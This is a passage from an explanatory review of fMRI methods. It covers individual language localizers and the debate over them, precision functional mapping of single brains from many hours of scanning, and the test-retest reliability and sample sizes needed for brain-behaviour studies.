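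Kube and colleagues tested the method in German. They scanned 24 healthy volunteers on two days and compared individually selected voxels with whole anatomical regions from a standard atlas. The average difference in response between sentences and nonwords was 0.28% of the signal in the individually selected voxels and 0.05% in the anatomical regions. The correlation between each person's responses across regions on the first day and those on the second averaged 0.82 for individual regions and 0.62 for anatomical regions.

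Part of this advantage comes simply from selecting responsive voxels. The anatomical regions included every voxel in a large area, while the individual regions included only the most responsive tenth of each search area. The study therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from letting the location differ between people. The comparison by Fedorenko and colleagues is more informative here because their group regions also contained only voxels that had passed a significance test.

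Localizers can also help when group studies disagree. Some earlier studies found that young children process language more evenly in both hemispheres than adults, while others found no difference. Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) used individual localizers in 273 children and 107 adults and found an adult-like preference for the left hemisphere by age four (*Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*). They suggest that group averaging and differences between tasks contributed to the earlier disagreement.

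### An atlas of the language network

Some studies can't use a localizer, and researchers can't add one after a study has ended. For these cases, Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues built an atlas from 806 people (*Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, 2022). In each person, they marked the 10% of voxels in the whole brain with the strongest statistical evidence of a language response. They then calculated the proportion of people who had a marked voxel at each location in the template.

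At most, 82% of people had a marked voxel at the same location in the left hemisphere, and 64% did in the right. Aligning people by the surface of the cortex instead raised these figures to 90% and 80%, which suggests that poor alignment explains part of the mismatch.

The atlas estimates how likely a location is to belong to a person's language network, which a map of average responses does not. If a group study reports activity at a location where the atlas value is 0.3, that location is probably outside the language network in about 70% of people. These percentages depend on the 10% rule. The weakest voxel marked in each person had an average t-value of 1.73, which is weak evidence that it responds to language. Lipkin and colleagues also made versions of the atlas with fixed significance thresholds, and these looked very similar.

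They recommend using a localizer whenever possible. Group regions based on the atlas underestimate the strength of language responses compared with regions defined in each person, although they do better than regions from a widely used anatomical atlas.

### The dispute over localizers

In 2006, the journal *NeuroImage* published a debate about whether researchers should use localizers. Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that localizer scans can be unnecessary and can bias the results. Saxe and colleagues defended localizers, and Friston and Henson (2006) replied in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*.

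Both sides accepted that a function's location can differ between people. Friston and Henson pointed out that researchers can also analyse people individually without a localizer session and report where each person's response peaks. They objected to running a separate scan and to averaging over all the voxels it selects.

They also expected localizers to disappear within years. Instead, researchers have kept making them faster and broader. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* presents a short version, and *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* presents one that covers many functions at once. However, the popularity of localizers does not resolve the objections to them.

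#### Is a separate scan necessary?

Friston and Henson preferred a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. For example, volunteers could view both faces and objects under two conditions, paying attention and distracted. The researcher finds face voxels by comparing responses to faces and objects, then tests the effect of attention in those voxels. In a balanced design the two comparisons are independent, so selecting voxels by one does not bias the other.

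Saxe and colleagues replied that the response to faces would still be biased, because the researcher had used it to select the voxels. Friston and Henson answered that nobody would use the same comparison to both select voxels and test them. They added that splitting the data makes a test less efficient than analysing it all together.

But some experiments need an unbiased estimate of the response used to define the region. In 1998, Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher studied an area that responds more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. They wanted to know whether it responded to the objects in the rooms or to the layout. In a second experiment, empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, which pointed to the layout. If they had selected voxels by their response to furnished rooms in that second experiment, they would have overestimated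 that response, and the response to empty rooms might have seemed weaker.

Rotating the runs avoids this bias without a separate session, and every run still contributes to the final measurement.

#### Do localizers increase statistical power?

Saxe and colleagues claimed that testing a few regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels gives a "massive increase in statistical power". Friston and Henson called this "nonsense", because the correction for multiple tests depends on how much of the brain the researcher searches. A voxel-by-voxel analysis restricted to the same small volume gets the same benefit.

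They are right that any analysis making only 13 tests can use an easier threshold. With the simplest correction, testing 13 regions requires a p-value below about 0.004 for each, while testing 100,000 voxels requires one below 0.0000005. But testing fewer voxels does not solve the alignment problem, because many people in a group analysis may still not respond at a given voxel.

#### Does averaging hide differences within a region?

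Friston and Henson argued that the average over a region gives an unbiased estimate of its response only if the response is the same throughout. Saxe and colleagues replied that researchers can test whether the response is uniform. For example, the pattern across voxels in the face area distinguished faces from other objects but did not distinguish bottles from shoes. They also noted that a single voxel already averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

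This objection also applies, on a smaller scale, to the strip of cortex. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledged that a region may respond to two tasks because the same tissue handles both or because separate groups of neurons lie side by side. A voxel-by-voxel map of one person's brain can separate these groups if they are large enough, but neither a localizer nor a standard group analysis can separate them if they are finely mixed.

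#### Do localizers make researchers overlook other regions?

Finding an effect in one region does not show that the effect is specific to that region, since the researcher may not have looked elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues recommended measuring several regions and checking whole-brain maps. Friston and Henson thought this made the localizer redundant, because a whole-brain analysis already covers every possible region.

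They also described how the fusiform face area had come to overshadow other face-selective regions. Localizers that compare faces with objects also find such regions in the occipital and superior temporal cortex, but many people outside the field think of the fusiform face area as the place where the brain processes faces.

#### Does the region stay the same across tasks?

Researchers who use a localizer assume that the voxels it finds are the ones that matter in the main experiment. Friston and Henson warned that a face localizer with a memory task might engage different regions from a main experiment with another task. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009) add in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* that a region's apparent location can also shift between two scans of the same person, which reduces sensitivity and biases the results.

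For language, the assumption has held up fairly well across tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues found similar maps whether people only read silently or also did a memory task. Voxels selected while people read also responded more to spoken sentences than to spoken nonwords.

#### Does a localizer assume the region it claims to find?

Friston and Henson argued that localizers can reveal only "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels". It would be circular to select voxels because they respond more strongly to sentences than to nonwords, then report that difference from the same data as a finding. Testing the voxels on held-back data avoids this circularity because the difference can fail to reappear, as it does in the example with 1,000 voxels of noise.

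Selecting regions with a localizer also does not determine how they respond to other stimuli. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, used the sentence localizer to find language regions, then showed people sentences with scrambled words. Swapping neighbouring words up to seven times did not reduce the regions' response. The response fell to the level of an unconnected word list only when the scrambling moved related words far apart.

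Researchers can also find a region without treating it as a single unit of the mind. Saxe and colleagues mention frontal and parietal regions that localizers find reliably. These regions respond during so many tasks that the researchers who studied them argued against treating them that way.

However, researchers who use localizers assume that the voxels they select in different people correspond to one another. Friston and Henson point out that some people may use one region for a task while others use an anatomically distinct one, and a localizer could lead researchers to treat the two as the same. Search areas limit this risk by restricting how far apart the matched voxels can be, but the voxels selected in two people within an area may still not overlap at all.

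A region can also lie outside every search area. Fedorenko and colleagues kept 16 areas, which on average contained only half of each person's responding voxels. They therefore recommended examining each person's whole-brain map alongside the selected regions.

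## Mapping one brain from many hours of scanning

Researchers use a localizer to find the regions that respond to one chosen contrast, within search areas derived from a group. Precision functional mapping instead covers a person's whole cortex. Researchers scan the same person for hours and draw the borders of that person's areas and networks from those scans alone. They reduce noise by averaging across that person's sessions rather than across people.

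### From repeated scans to a map of networks

Gordon, Laumann and colleagues (2017), in *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains*, mapped ten adults in six steps:

1. **Scan repeatedly.** Each person came in for 90 minutes of functional scanning on ten days. They looked at a cross for 30 minutes, then did tasks such as moving a hand or judging faces, scenes and words. This gave five hours of rest and about six hours of tasks per person. Two more sessions recorded the brain's anatomy.
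2. **Remove movement.** Head movement creates false correlations between brain regions. The researchers discarded every resting image in which the head had shifted or turned by more than 0.2 millimetres in total since the previous image. They lost 28% of the images on average and 67% in the worst case, which still left almost two hours. They also removed signals common to the whole brain.
3. **Find borders between areas.** For every point on the cortex, software calculates how strongly its signal correlates with the signal everywhere else. Neighbouring points in the same area have almost identical correlation maps. Where the maps change abruptly, the software draws a border, and the borders enclose patches called parcels.
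4. **Group points into networks.** The researchers keep only the strongest correlations, from 0.3% to 5% of all pairs, and treat them as links. They ignore pairs less than 30 millimetres apart, because smoothing alone makes neighbours correlate. An algorithm called Infomap then searches for "communities", groups of points in which a walker following links at random would tend to stay. Each community is a candidate network. Running the algorithm on parcels instead of points gives nearly the same map.
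5. **Name the networks.** Infomap does not name the communities, so the researchers compare them with standard networks from 120 other people. Each standard network gives its name to the community with the highest Jaccard overlap, which is the number of locations the two share divided by the number in either. An overlap below 0.1 does not count as a match.
6. **Check the map against tasks.** If the borders are real, the response to a task should be fairly even within each patch of a network and change at its edge. The task scans play no part in drawing the map, so they can show that it is wrong.

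### One man, 84 sessions

The method began with Russell Poldrack, then a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, he wanted to know how a healthy brain varies from day to day but doubted that any volunteer would come in often enough. He scanned himself more than 100 times over 18 months, starting in September 2012.

Timothy Laumann, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis, expected Poldrack's networks to look like the group average. One area looked so different that Laumann first thought of it as a hole in Poldrack's head. His adviser told him to run the analysis again, and it took several months to convince him that the difference was real.

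In *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*, Laumann, Gordon and colleagues (2015) used 84 of the resting sessions, 14 hours in all. They divided Poldrack's cortex into 616 parcels, compared with 333 in their earlier group map. They think the finer division was possible mainly because they did not have to align different people's brains.

To test the parcels, the researchers randomly rotated the whole pattern of borders around the cortex 1,000 times. In 22 of 27 task comparisons, Poldrack's responses fell inside the real parcels more often than inside the rotated ones. The borders also followed the boundary between his first and second visual areas, which the researchers had located separately with a moving visual pattern.

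Most of Poldrack's networks had the same general layout as the average of 120 people, but the details differed in many places. For example, the group map assigns two neighbouring spots in the lateral frontal cortex to the frontoparietal network, and in the average both spots have nearly the same long-range connections. In Poldrack, only the rear spot belonged to that network. The front one belonged to the cingulo-opercular network and had very different connections. (Both networks respond during demanding tasks.)

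Two of the other differences probably arose because Poldrack kept his eyes closed in the scanner, while the comparison group had looked at a cross. He had a separate network in primary visual cortex and lacked one for the lateral part of the motor cortex. The researchers therefore scanned him again in St. Louis with the group's scanner settings, for 100 minutes with his eyes closed and 100 minutes with them open. Whether his eyes were open or closed mainly affected visual and motor regions, so it could not explain the difference in the frontal cortex, which appeared again in the new scans.

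A second man, scanned for five hours, also differed from the group average in small frontal and parietal regions, but these were in different places from Poldrack's.

### The Midnight Scan Club

The second man was Nico Dosenbach, a neurologist at Washington University. He and his colleague Steve Nelson wanted to map ten people. Scanning was much cheaper after midnight, so every session of Gordon and colleagues' study began at midnight, and the group called itself the Midnight Scan Club.

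The study compared scanning one person for a long time with scanning many people briefly. In individual maps, movements of the hand, foot and tongue each activated a distinct part of the motor cortex. Averaging all the data from all ten people gave statistically strong responses, but these responses spread over large areas, including white matter. Averaging only one session from each person, so that the group had as much data as a single individual, gave very few significant responses.

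#### Patches missing from the average

The network maps shared their main features. All ten people had default-network regions in the usual places, for example. But many people also had small patches that the average map did not show:

| Network | Location of the patch | People with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 7 of 10 |
| Lateral visual | Lateral parietal cortex | 6 of 10 |
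| Cingulo-opercular | Front of the middle and inferior frontal gyri | 5 of 10 |
| Frontoparietal | Middle cingulate cortex | 5 of 10 |

The salience patch in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is surprising because researchers have long treated this region, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, as a core part of the default network. In one participant, the patch correlated with distant salience regions but not with the default network, while a spot right next to it correlated with the default network. In the group average, the two spots had almost the same connections.

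Most of the ten people had the patch, but it is small and its position varies, so averaging hid it.

#### A centre that nobody had

Averaging also produced a feature that none of the ten people had. Researchers often draw brain networks as diagrams in which each link pulls the parcels it connects together, like a spring. In the average diagram, the frontoparietal network and the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention to places, sat in the middle. Earlier studies had found the same arrangement, and some researchers took it as a sign that these two networks integrate information from the rest of the brain.

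No individual diagram had these networks at its centre. In eight people, the networks for higher mental functions formed a ring, and in the other two they formed a line. The middle of the ring contained single parcels from various networks.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that averaging across people mixed signals from different networks. Suppose a location belongs to network A in half of the people and to network B in the other half. In each person, it has a correlation of 0.6 with its own network and 0 with the other. In the group average, its correlation with both networks is 0.3. If the researcher keeps all links above 0.2, the location is linked to both networks and the springs pull it between them, even though nobody in the group has a location that links A and B. Frontoparietal regions are among those that vary most between people, so this mixing should affect them especially.

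#### Do the individual borders mean anything?

In eight of the ten people, task responses fitted the person's own network map better than they fitted anyone else's. One of the other two repeatedly reported falling asleep in the scanner.

Gordon and colleagues also checked the maps against anatomy. In each person, they located a region rich in myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. This region is probably the motion-sensitive visual area MT+, and its position varied from person to person. Each person's region fell entirely within one network on their own map but did not fit the network borders on other people's maps. The myelin measure comes from structural images, so noise in the functional scans cannot explain the match.

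### Structure that people share

Individual maps also revealed features that many people share but that averages had hidden. The clearest case is the default network, which Braga and Buckner found to consist of two networks, A and B. In each of their four participants, they used 12 sessions to choose pairs of neighbouring spots, one from each network, and the other 12 to test whether the two spots had different connections. They tested five parts of the cortex in each person, and all 20 tests were significant. When they applied one person's spots to another person's scans, the pattern largely disappeared.

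The two networks lie side by side in at least eight parts of the cortex. Only network A correlates with the parahippocampal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus and is closely linked to memory. Both networks fall mostly within the outline of the default network on the group map.

A later study with higher-resolution scans, *Parallel distributed networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition*, found networks A and B in all five of its participants. Early evidence for other divisions was weaker. Braga and Buckner also split the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks into two each, but these splits were clear in only two of their four participants. The other two had blurrier maps, and the researchers could not identify why.

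#### Patches in the prefrontal cortex

The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, is harder to map by averaging because it varies so much between people. Group studies often show the same large areas responding to many tasks, so some theories describe the region as general-purpose or as a series of gradual transitions. Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, scanned ten adults for about two hours at rest and six hours during 11 tasks. They compared the individual maps with an average map from 37 other people.

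In the group-average map, the frontoparietal network covered 36% of the lateral prefrontal cortex, mostly in one large region. In individuals, it covered a mean of 25% and was often broken into separate patches. Only one of the ten people had a large continuous region like the one in the group-average map.

Averaging across people can make a network look larger than it is in any of them. In a simple example, four people each have a stretch of cortex with four positions. Three positions belong to the frontoparietal network and one belongs to the language network, but the language position is different in each person. The frontoparietal network covers 75% of the stretch in everyone, and at each position, three of the four people have it. A group map that gives each position its most common network would therefore assign the whole stretch to the frontoparietal network and omit the language network.

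Similarly, in the real data, four of the ten people had language patches in the middle of an area that the average map labels as part of the frontoparietal network. These patches responded to language but not to a spatial memory task, while the person's own frontoparietal regions nearby did the opposite. In the other six people, regions of the same size and location did not respond more strongly to language than to spatial memory. Averaging all ten people would make this part of the cortex appear to serve both functions.

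The tasks also helped show what the two default networks do. Within the lateral prefrontal cortex, network A responded most when people remembered past events or imagined future ones, and network B responded most when they thought about other people's thoughts.

Eight of the tasks measured cognitive control, such as keeping items in memory or ignoring distractions. Activation maps for different control tasks in the same person had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.27 for the same task in different people. The layout of a person's brain therefore affected these maps more than the choice of control task did.

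Control tasks often produced the strongest activity near borders between the frontoparietal, dorsal attention and cingulo-opercular networks. Ladwig and colleagues suggest that these borders may help the networks exchange information. But fMRI signals spread slightly into neighbouring tissue, so some of the activity measured at the borders could be signal that spread from the networks on either side.

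Despite these differences, nine of the ten people shared an arrangement that the average did not show. Near the front of the region, a language patch and a dorsal attention patch sat right beside a cingulo-opercular patch. The tenth person lacked the language patch on the map, although the connections there suggested one. The researchers then examined six people from another dataset, recorded with a stronger scanner, and found the arrangement in five. The frontoparietal network was again smaller in individuals, at 24% compared with 36% in the average.

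The study's preprint (Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues, 2025) lists other shared features that group data had obscured. One is the somato-cognitive action network, first described in 2023, which the study groups with the networks for sensation and movement.

#### Depression and childhood

Ladwig and colleagues drew their maps with a method from a 2024 study of depression by Charles Lynch and colleagues. The layout of the prefrontal cortex matters in medicine partly because magnetic stimulation of its front part is an effective treatment for major depression, though nobody knows exactly how it works. In eight of the ten people Ladwig and colleagues mapped, seven networks came close together in this area. Stimulating one spot there might affect several networks at once, although they did not test this.

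Braga and Buckner note that two neighbouring spots can belong to different networks, so stimulating the same template coordinates in two patients may affect different networks.

Individual maps can also show how differences between people develop. Demeter, Feigelis and colleagues (2025), in *Precision functional mapping reveals less inter-individual variability in the child vs. adult*, mapped 12 children aged 8 to 11. Children tend to move more than adults do in the scanner, but the researchers still had 1 to 5.5 hours of data per child after removing images with too much movement.

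Every child's brain had places where the connections differed clearly from an average across children. These places overlapped well between two halves of the same child's data and much less between children. The children differed from one another less than the adults of the Midnight Scan Club did, which suggests that brains become more individual as people grow up. But the study compared different people at different ages, so it did not observe this change in any one person.

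### Few volunteers, high costs and borrowed names

Both men in the study by Laumann and colleagues were among its authors, who warned that some features of the two brains could be peculiar to people willing to experiment on themselves so extensively. Two of the ten members of the Midnight Scan Club were also study authors, and the other eight came from the Washington University community. The ten had an average IQ of 129.

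Even with typical volunteers, ten people are too few to show how common a feature is. If the ten were a random sample and seven had the feature, the 95% confidence interval for its prevalence would run from about 35% to 93%. The sample is also too small to show whether differences between brains matter for behaviour. Gordon and colleagues calculated that they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation with a test score only if it was at least 0.71.

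Later studies recruited outsiders. Braga and Buckner paid volunteers who had no connection with Harvard, where the scanning took place. Three of the seven who enrolled left during a two-week trial period, and the other four completed all 24 sessions. Randy Buckner told The Transmitter that people who find one session easy have no problem coming back 20 or 30 times. Long studies may therefore still select people who tolerate scanning unusually well. But the parallel default networks and the prefrontal patches have now appeared in several groups, so they are unlikely to exist only in scientists who scan themselves.

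Individual layouts also seem to last. *Functional brain organization is stable within individuals across years* reports that they remained largely stable for up to 13 years, and its data include a ten-year follow-up of Poldrack.

#### Cost

Dosenbach expected scanning ten people to cost more than $100,000 at normal rates. A 90% discount for scanning at night reduced the cost to about $12,000, but researchers cannot scan everyone for hours in studies of thousands of people.

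*A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* (Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes template matching, an approach that needs less scanning. For each point in a person's brain, software compares the point's connections with the typical connections of each standard network and chooses the best match. The atlas contains individual maps for more than 9,900 people, many based on only ten minutes of data.

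The researchers tested the approach on ten children by mapping two halves of each child's data separately. On a scale where 1 means identical maps, agreement between the halves was 0.42 with template matching and 0.37 with Infomap. But template matching also made maps of different children more alike, so part of its consistency may come from the templates rather than the child's brain.

The two designs can also complement each other, since a few long scans can reveal which features exist and large studies can estimate how common they are. *Using precision approaches to improve brain-behavior prediction* (2025) discusses combining the two designs to predict behaviour.

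#### Names from the group

Even precise individual maps usually take their network names from a group, and the choice of name can create an apparent difference between people. In the Midnight Scan Club, the maps placed the motion-sensitive area MT+ in the lateral visual network for seven people and in the dorsal attention network for three, but its connections were broadly similar in all ten. Gordon and colleagues concluded that the difference was probably in the naming.

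The same problem affects some of their findings about whole networks. In two people, the dorsal attention network had no links to the frontoparietal network. It also seemed to include visual regions in place of its usual regions in the upper parietal lobe. The researchers suspect that the label referred to a partly different network in these two people.

Researchers can check a patch's network name by looking at the patch's connections, as Gordon and colleagues did for the salience patch, or by testing its response to tasks. They can also repeat the analysis with different templates. Ladwig and colleagues did this with another standard set of networks and again found that averaging exaggerated the frontoparietal network. None of these checks helps with a network missing from the templates. Laumann and colleagues labelled several such communities in Poldrack's brain "unknown", but the communities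 appeared only when the researchers kept very few links, so they may not be separate networks.

#### What can unique brains have in common?

*Dense Phenotyping of Human Brain Network Organization Using Precision fMRI* (Annual Review of Psychology, 2025) argues that common principles of brain organisation emerge from fine details, even when those details vary between people.

The studies of parallel networks and prefrontal patches support this argument because they found that people share relationships between regions rather than coordinates. For example, default networks A and B lie next to each other in many parts of the cortex, even though their borders differ from person to person. A researcher can look for such a relationship in each brain and then count how many people have it.

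People who search a few detailed maps for common patterns may find some by chance. Ladwig and colleagues found the arrangement of three prefrontal patches by examining their ten maps by eye. Finding it in five of six new people is therefore better evidence than finding it in nine of the original ten.

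## How reliable individual maps are

Two people's brain maps may differ because their brains differ or because the scans are noisy. To find out, researchers scan the same people again and check whether the same differences reappear. They call the agreement between repeated measurements test-retest reliability.

The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between people:

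ICC = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variance of people's true values, and W is the variance that error adds to a single measurement. Suppose the true strength of people's language responses has a variance of 1, and one scan adds error with a variance of 4. The ICC is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so four fifths of the variance in the results comes from error. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.4 as poor and values above 0.6 as good. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) cites recommended minimums of 0.8 for clinical use and 0.9 for interpreting one person's result.

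A reliable measurement can still be invalid, meaning that it does not measure what the researcher thinks it does. In the strip of cortex, every scan of person 1 shows no response to language at position 4, but it would be wrong to conclude that this person's brain does not respond to language, because the language region lies at positions 1 and 2. Errors can be repeatable too. Someone who fidgets in every session may show similar false correlations each time.

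### Why tasks that work on everyone separate people poorly

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) shows that an effect can be useless for telling people apart even if it appears in nearly every study, which is what experimenters often mean by "reliable". In one task, 40 students saw a large letter made up of small letters and identified either the large one or the small ones. They were faster with the large letter, and this advantage was strong and about the same size on average in two sessions three weeks apart. But its ICC was 0, because students with a large advantage in one session did not tend to have a large one in the other.

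The paradox arises because differences between people have opposite effects on the two statistics. They raise the ICC, but they also raise the standard error of the group mean, which makes an average effect harder to detect. Two invented tasks with equally precise measurements show the conflict:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Standard deviation of people's true effects | 10 ms | 40 ms |
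| Standard deviation of measurement error | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| ICC | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean divided by standard error, 25 people | 11.2 | 5.6 |

Many standard tasks come from experimental research, where small differences between people are an advantage because they make the average effect more dependable. Researchers who want to compare people need tasks on which people differ more.

Hedge and colleagues tested seven well-known tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. The ICC of this slowdown was 0.60 in one sample and 0.66 in another. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows, and the slowdown caused by the distracting arrows had ICCs of 0.40 and 0.57. The tendency to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right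 had an ICC of only 0.22.

#### What subtraction removes

All these effects are differences between two conditions, and so are most brain activation maps. In the first flanker sample, reaction times had ICCs of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.40. Subtraction removes whatever the conditions share, including a person's general speed, while the errors in both remain. If the two conditions have equal variances,

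reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation between conditions) / (1 − correlation between conditions)

If two measures have an average reliability of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.6, their difference has a reliability of 0.9. If their correlation is 0.9, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.6.

Infantolino, Luking and colleagues (2018), in *Robust is not necessarily reliable*, found an extreme case in the brain. They scanned 139 girls aged 8 to 14 while the girls matched emotional faces or simple shapes. The amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, responded much more strongly to faces. The researchers then compared the two halves of each girl's scan. The response to faces had a reliability of 0.97 and the response to shapes 0.95, but the difference between the two had a reliability of −0.06. Girls with a strong response to faces also had a strong response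 to shapes, with a correlation of 0.97, so subtracting one from the other left almost no stable differences between the girls. Other researchers had used this difference to study anxiety, genes and psychiatric illness.

Low reliability can also weaken comparisons between groups, such as patients and healthy people. Measurement error widens the spread within both groups, so the same difference in means is harder to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* corrects earlier papers that had dismissed this problem.

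Researchers can make estimates more reliable by improving a task or collecting more trials. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a flanker task and a combined task, modified so that people had to process the conflicting information. Both gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials. An ICC therefore describes a particular version of a task and amount of data. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* adds that some tasks may need several sessions, because more trials on one day do not average out changes from day to day.

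### How many minutes a network map needs

Resting-state studies commonly scan each person for five to ten minutes. Laumann and colleagues could test how much data it takes to map one brain reliably because they had 84 scanning sessions of Russell Poldrack, each with about nine minutes of data. They repeatedly split the sessions at random into two halves. They calculated the correlation between every pair of parcels using all the data from one half, then checked how closely smaller amounts of data from the other half reproduced those correlations.

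| Data from the other half | Correlation with the first half |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 0.82 |
| 27 minutes | 0.92 |
| 90 minutes | 0.97 |
| All 42 sessions | 0.99 |

The first extra sessions help most. Laumann and colleagues explain the curve with the formula

r = 1 / √(1 + x²)

where x² is mainly the noise variance divided by the real variance among connections, and shrinks in proportion to the amount of data. A correlation of 0.82 at nine minutes means that x² is about 0.49. Three times as much data reduces it to 0.16, which predicts a correlation of 0.93, and ten times as much predicts 0.98. Both predictions are close to the measured values.

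These correlations compare a short scan with a nearly noise-free reference. Two nine-minute scans would correlate less with each other, because both contain noise. If their errors are independent, the expected correlation is about 0.82², or 0.67.

Spreading the scanning over several days also helps. Eight segments of just over a minute, each from a different session, matched the other half at least as well as nine continuous minutes from one session. A single session includes whatever was unusual about that day, such as drowsiness.

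#### Borders need more data than connections

Nine minutes of scanning measured Poldrack's connections fairly well but mapped his parcels poorly. Laumann and colleagues compared parcel maps using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient was 0.87 between maps from two separate sets of 42 sessions, but only about 0.27 between a map from one nine-minute session and a map from 42 sessions.

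A likely reason is that borders depend on small differences between the correlation maps of neighbouring points. Subtracting one map from the other removes most of the signal but leaves much of the noise, as in the amygdala study. How much scanning a researcher needs therefore depends on the question, and a scan long enough to estimate connection strengths may be too short for drawing borders.

#### A stable pattern that everyone shares

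A correlation of 0.82 also does not show that nine minutes are enough to find what is unusual about a person. Laumann and colleagues calculated it across the connections of one brain, and much of the pattern of those connections is common to everyone. For example, visual regions correlate with one another in nearly all people, so two scans look alike even if they come from different people.

An ICC for a single connection removes this shared pattern because it compares the same connection across people. *The YOUth cohort study* cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which the average ICC of single connections was only 0.29. Laumann and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers needed at least 25 minutes of scanning, and in some cases up to four hours, to distinguish an individual from the group.

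### The dispute over task activation

Elliott and colleagues collected 56 articles in which researchers had scanned people twice during the same task and reported ICCs for the activity of particular brain regions. The articles covered more than 1,000 people and 66 versions of tasks. The average ICC was 0.397 in the 77 sets of results that reported every ICC. It was 0.705 in 13 others, where researchers had reported only ICCs above some threshold, which made the measurements look much more reliable.

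Many of these studies were small or old, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed two recent datasets. The Human Connectome Project had scanned 45 people twice during seven tasks, about 140 days apart. The Dunedin Study in New Zealand had scanned 20 people twice during four tasks, about 79 days apart. Every task activated its target region strongly in the group average, but the ICCs of these regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Average cortical thickness had ICCs of about 0.95 in the same people, so the scanners did not cause the low ICCs.

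Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure* that these results gave too negative a picture. They objected to the small samples, the choice of tasks and the use of average activity in single regions. They found that measures combining many voxels, with weights chosen by machine learning, had ICCs above 0.75 over short intervals in eight studies of pain and a study of more than 300 people viewing emotional images.

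Kragel and colleagues also argued that some uses of fMRI do not require stable differences between people. A researcher may only want to know whether someone is in a particular mental state, such as pain. The team called the ability to detect a state consistently "task reliability", and found that it was excellent in the same Human Connectome Project data over about four months.

This second argument does not show that the measures Elliott and colleagues criticised are reliable. A region can respond more to faces than to shapes in everyone at every visit, yet rank people differently each time. The pain results are a better reply because they show that some fMRI measures do separate people reliably. But those results come from newer measures repeated over short intervals, while Elliott and colleagues examined region averages, which many researchers still use, from scans that were often months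 apart.

Neither side tested where a person's regions lie. Elliott and colleagues measured how strongly people responded in regions taken from an anatomical atlas or placed around the group's peak response. A person's response could vary in strength from visit to visit while staying in the same place. The language maps of Fedorenko and colleagues, for instance, were much more alike within a person than between people. A low ICC for response strength is a reason to be careful about saying that one person's region responds more strongly than another's, but it does not show that an individual's map of locations is unreliable.

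### More people or more scans?

A researcher with money for 20 scans can scan 20 people once or fewer people several times. If N people each have n scans, the variance of the group mean is

B/N + W/(N × n)

The first term comes from differences between people and the second from measurement error. Averaging n scans of one person divides the error variance by n, so the reliability of each person's average is B / (B + W/n). With B = 1 and W = 4, as in the first example, 20 scans give these results:

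| Design | Variance of the group mean | Reliability of each person's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 1 scan each | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 people, 2 scans each | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 people, 4 scans each | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 person, 20 scans | 1.20 | 0.83 |

Measurement error contributes 0.2 to the variance of the group mean in every design, because the total number of scans stays the same. Only the contribution from differences between people changes. The best way to estimate a population average is therefore to scan as many people as possible, once each. With only five people, each would need 16 scans, or 80 in total, to match the precision of 20 people scanned once.

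The order of the designs in the table reverses when the goal is to describe individuals. The dense-scanning studies used designs near the bottom, which map a few people well but estimate the population average poorly.

### Why brain-behaviour studies need thousands of people

Some studies ask whether people with a certain brain feature also tend to have a certain trait, such as higher cognitive ability. These studies need reliable measurements and many people. Measurement error weakens the correlation they observe:

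observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the brain measure × reliability of the trait measure)

A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between a brain measure and a trait, if both are measured perfectly. Elliott and colleagues calculate that it needs more than 214 if the brain measure is only as reliable as the average in their meta-analysis, even if the trait is still measured perfectly.

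In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) found that the true correlations between brain features and traits are usually much smaller than 0.3. They used three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. In the main analysis, of 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in separate data was 0.16.

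With 25 people, a typical sample size for brain-imaging studies, chance alone can shift the correlation between a brain feature and a trait by about 0.5 in either direction, so two studies of the same feature and trait can find opposite results. Chance will have exaggerated most of the correlations that reach significance, and journals are more likely to publish these. Even when a dataset was split into halves of nearly 2,000 people each, only 25% of the significant correlations in one half reappeared in the other.

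#### What longer scans can and can't fix

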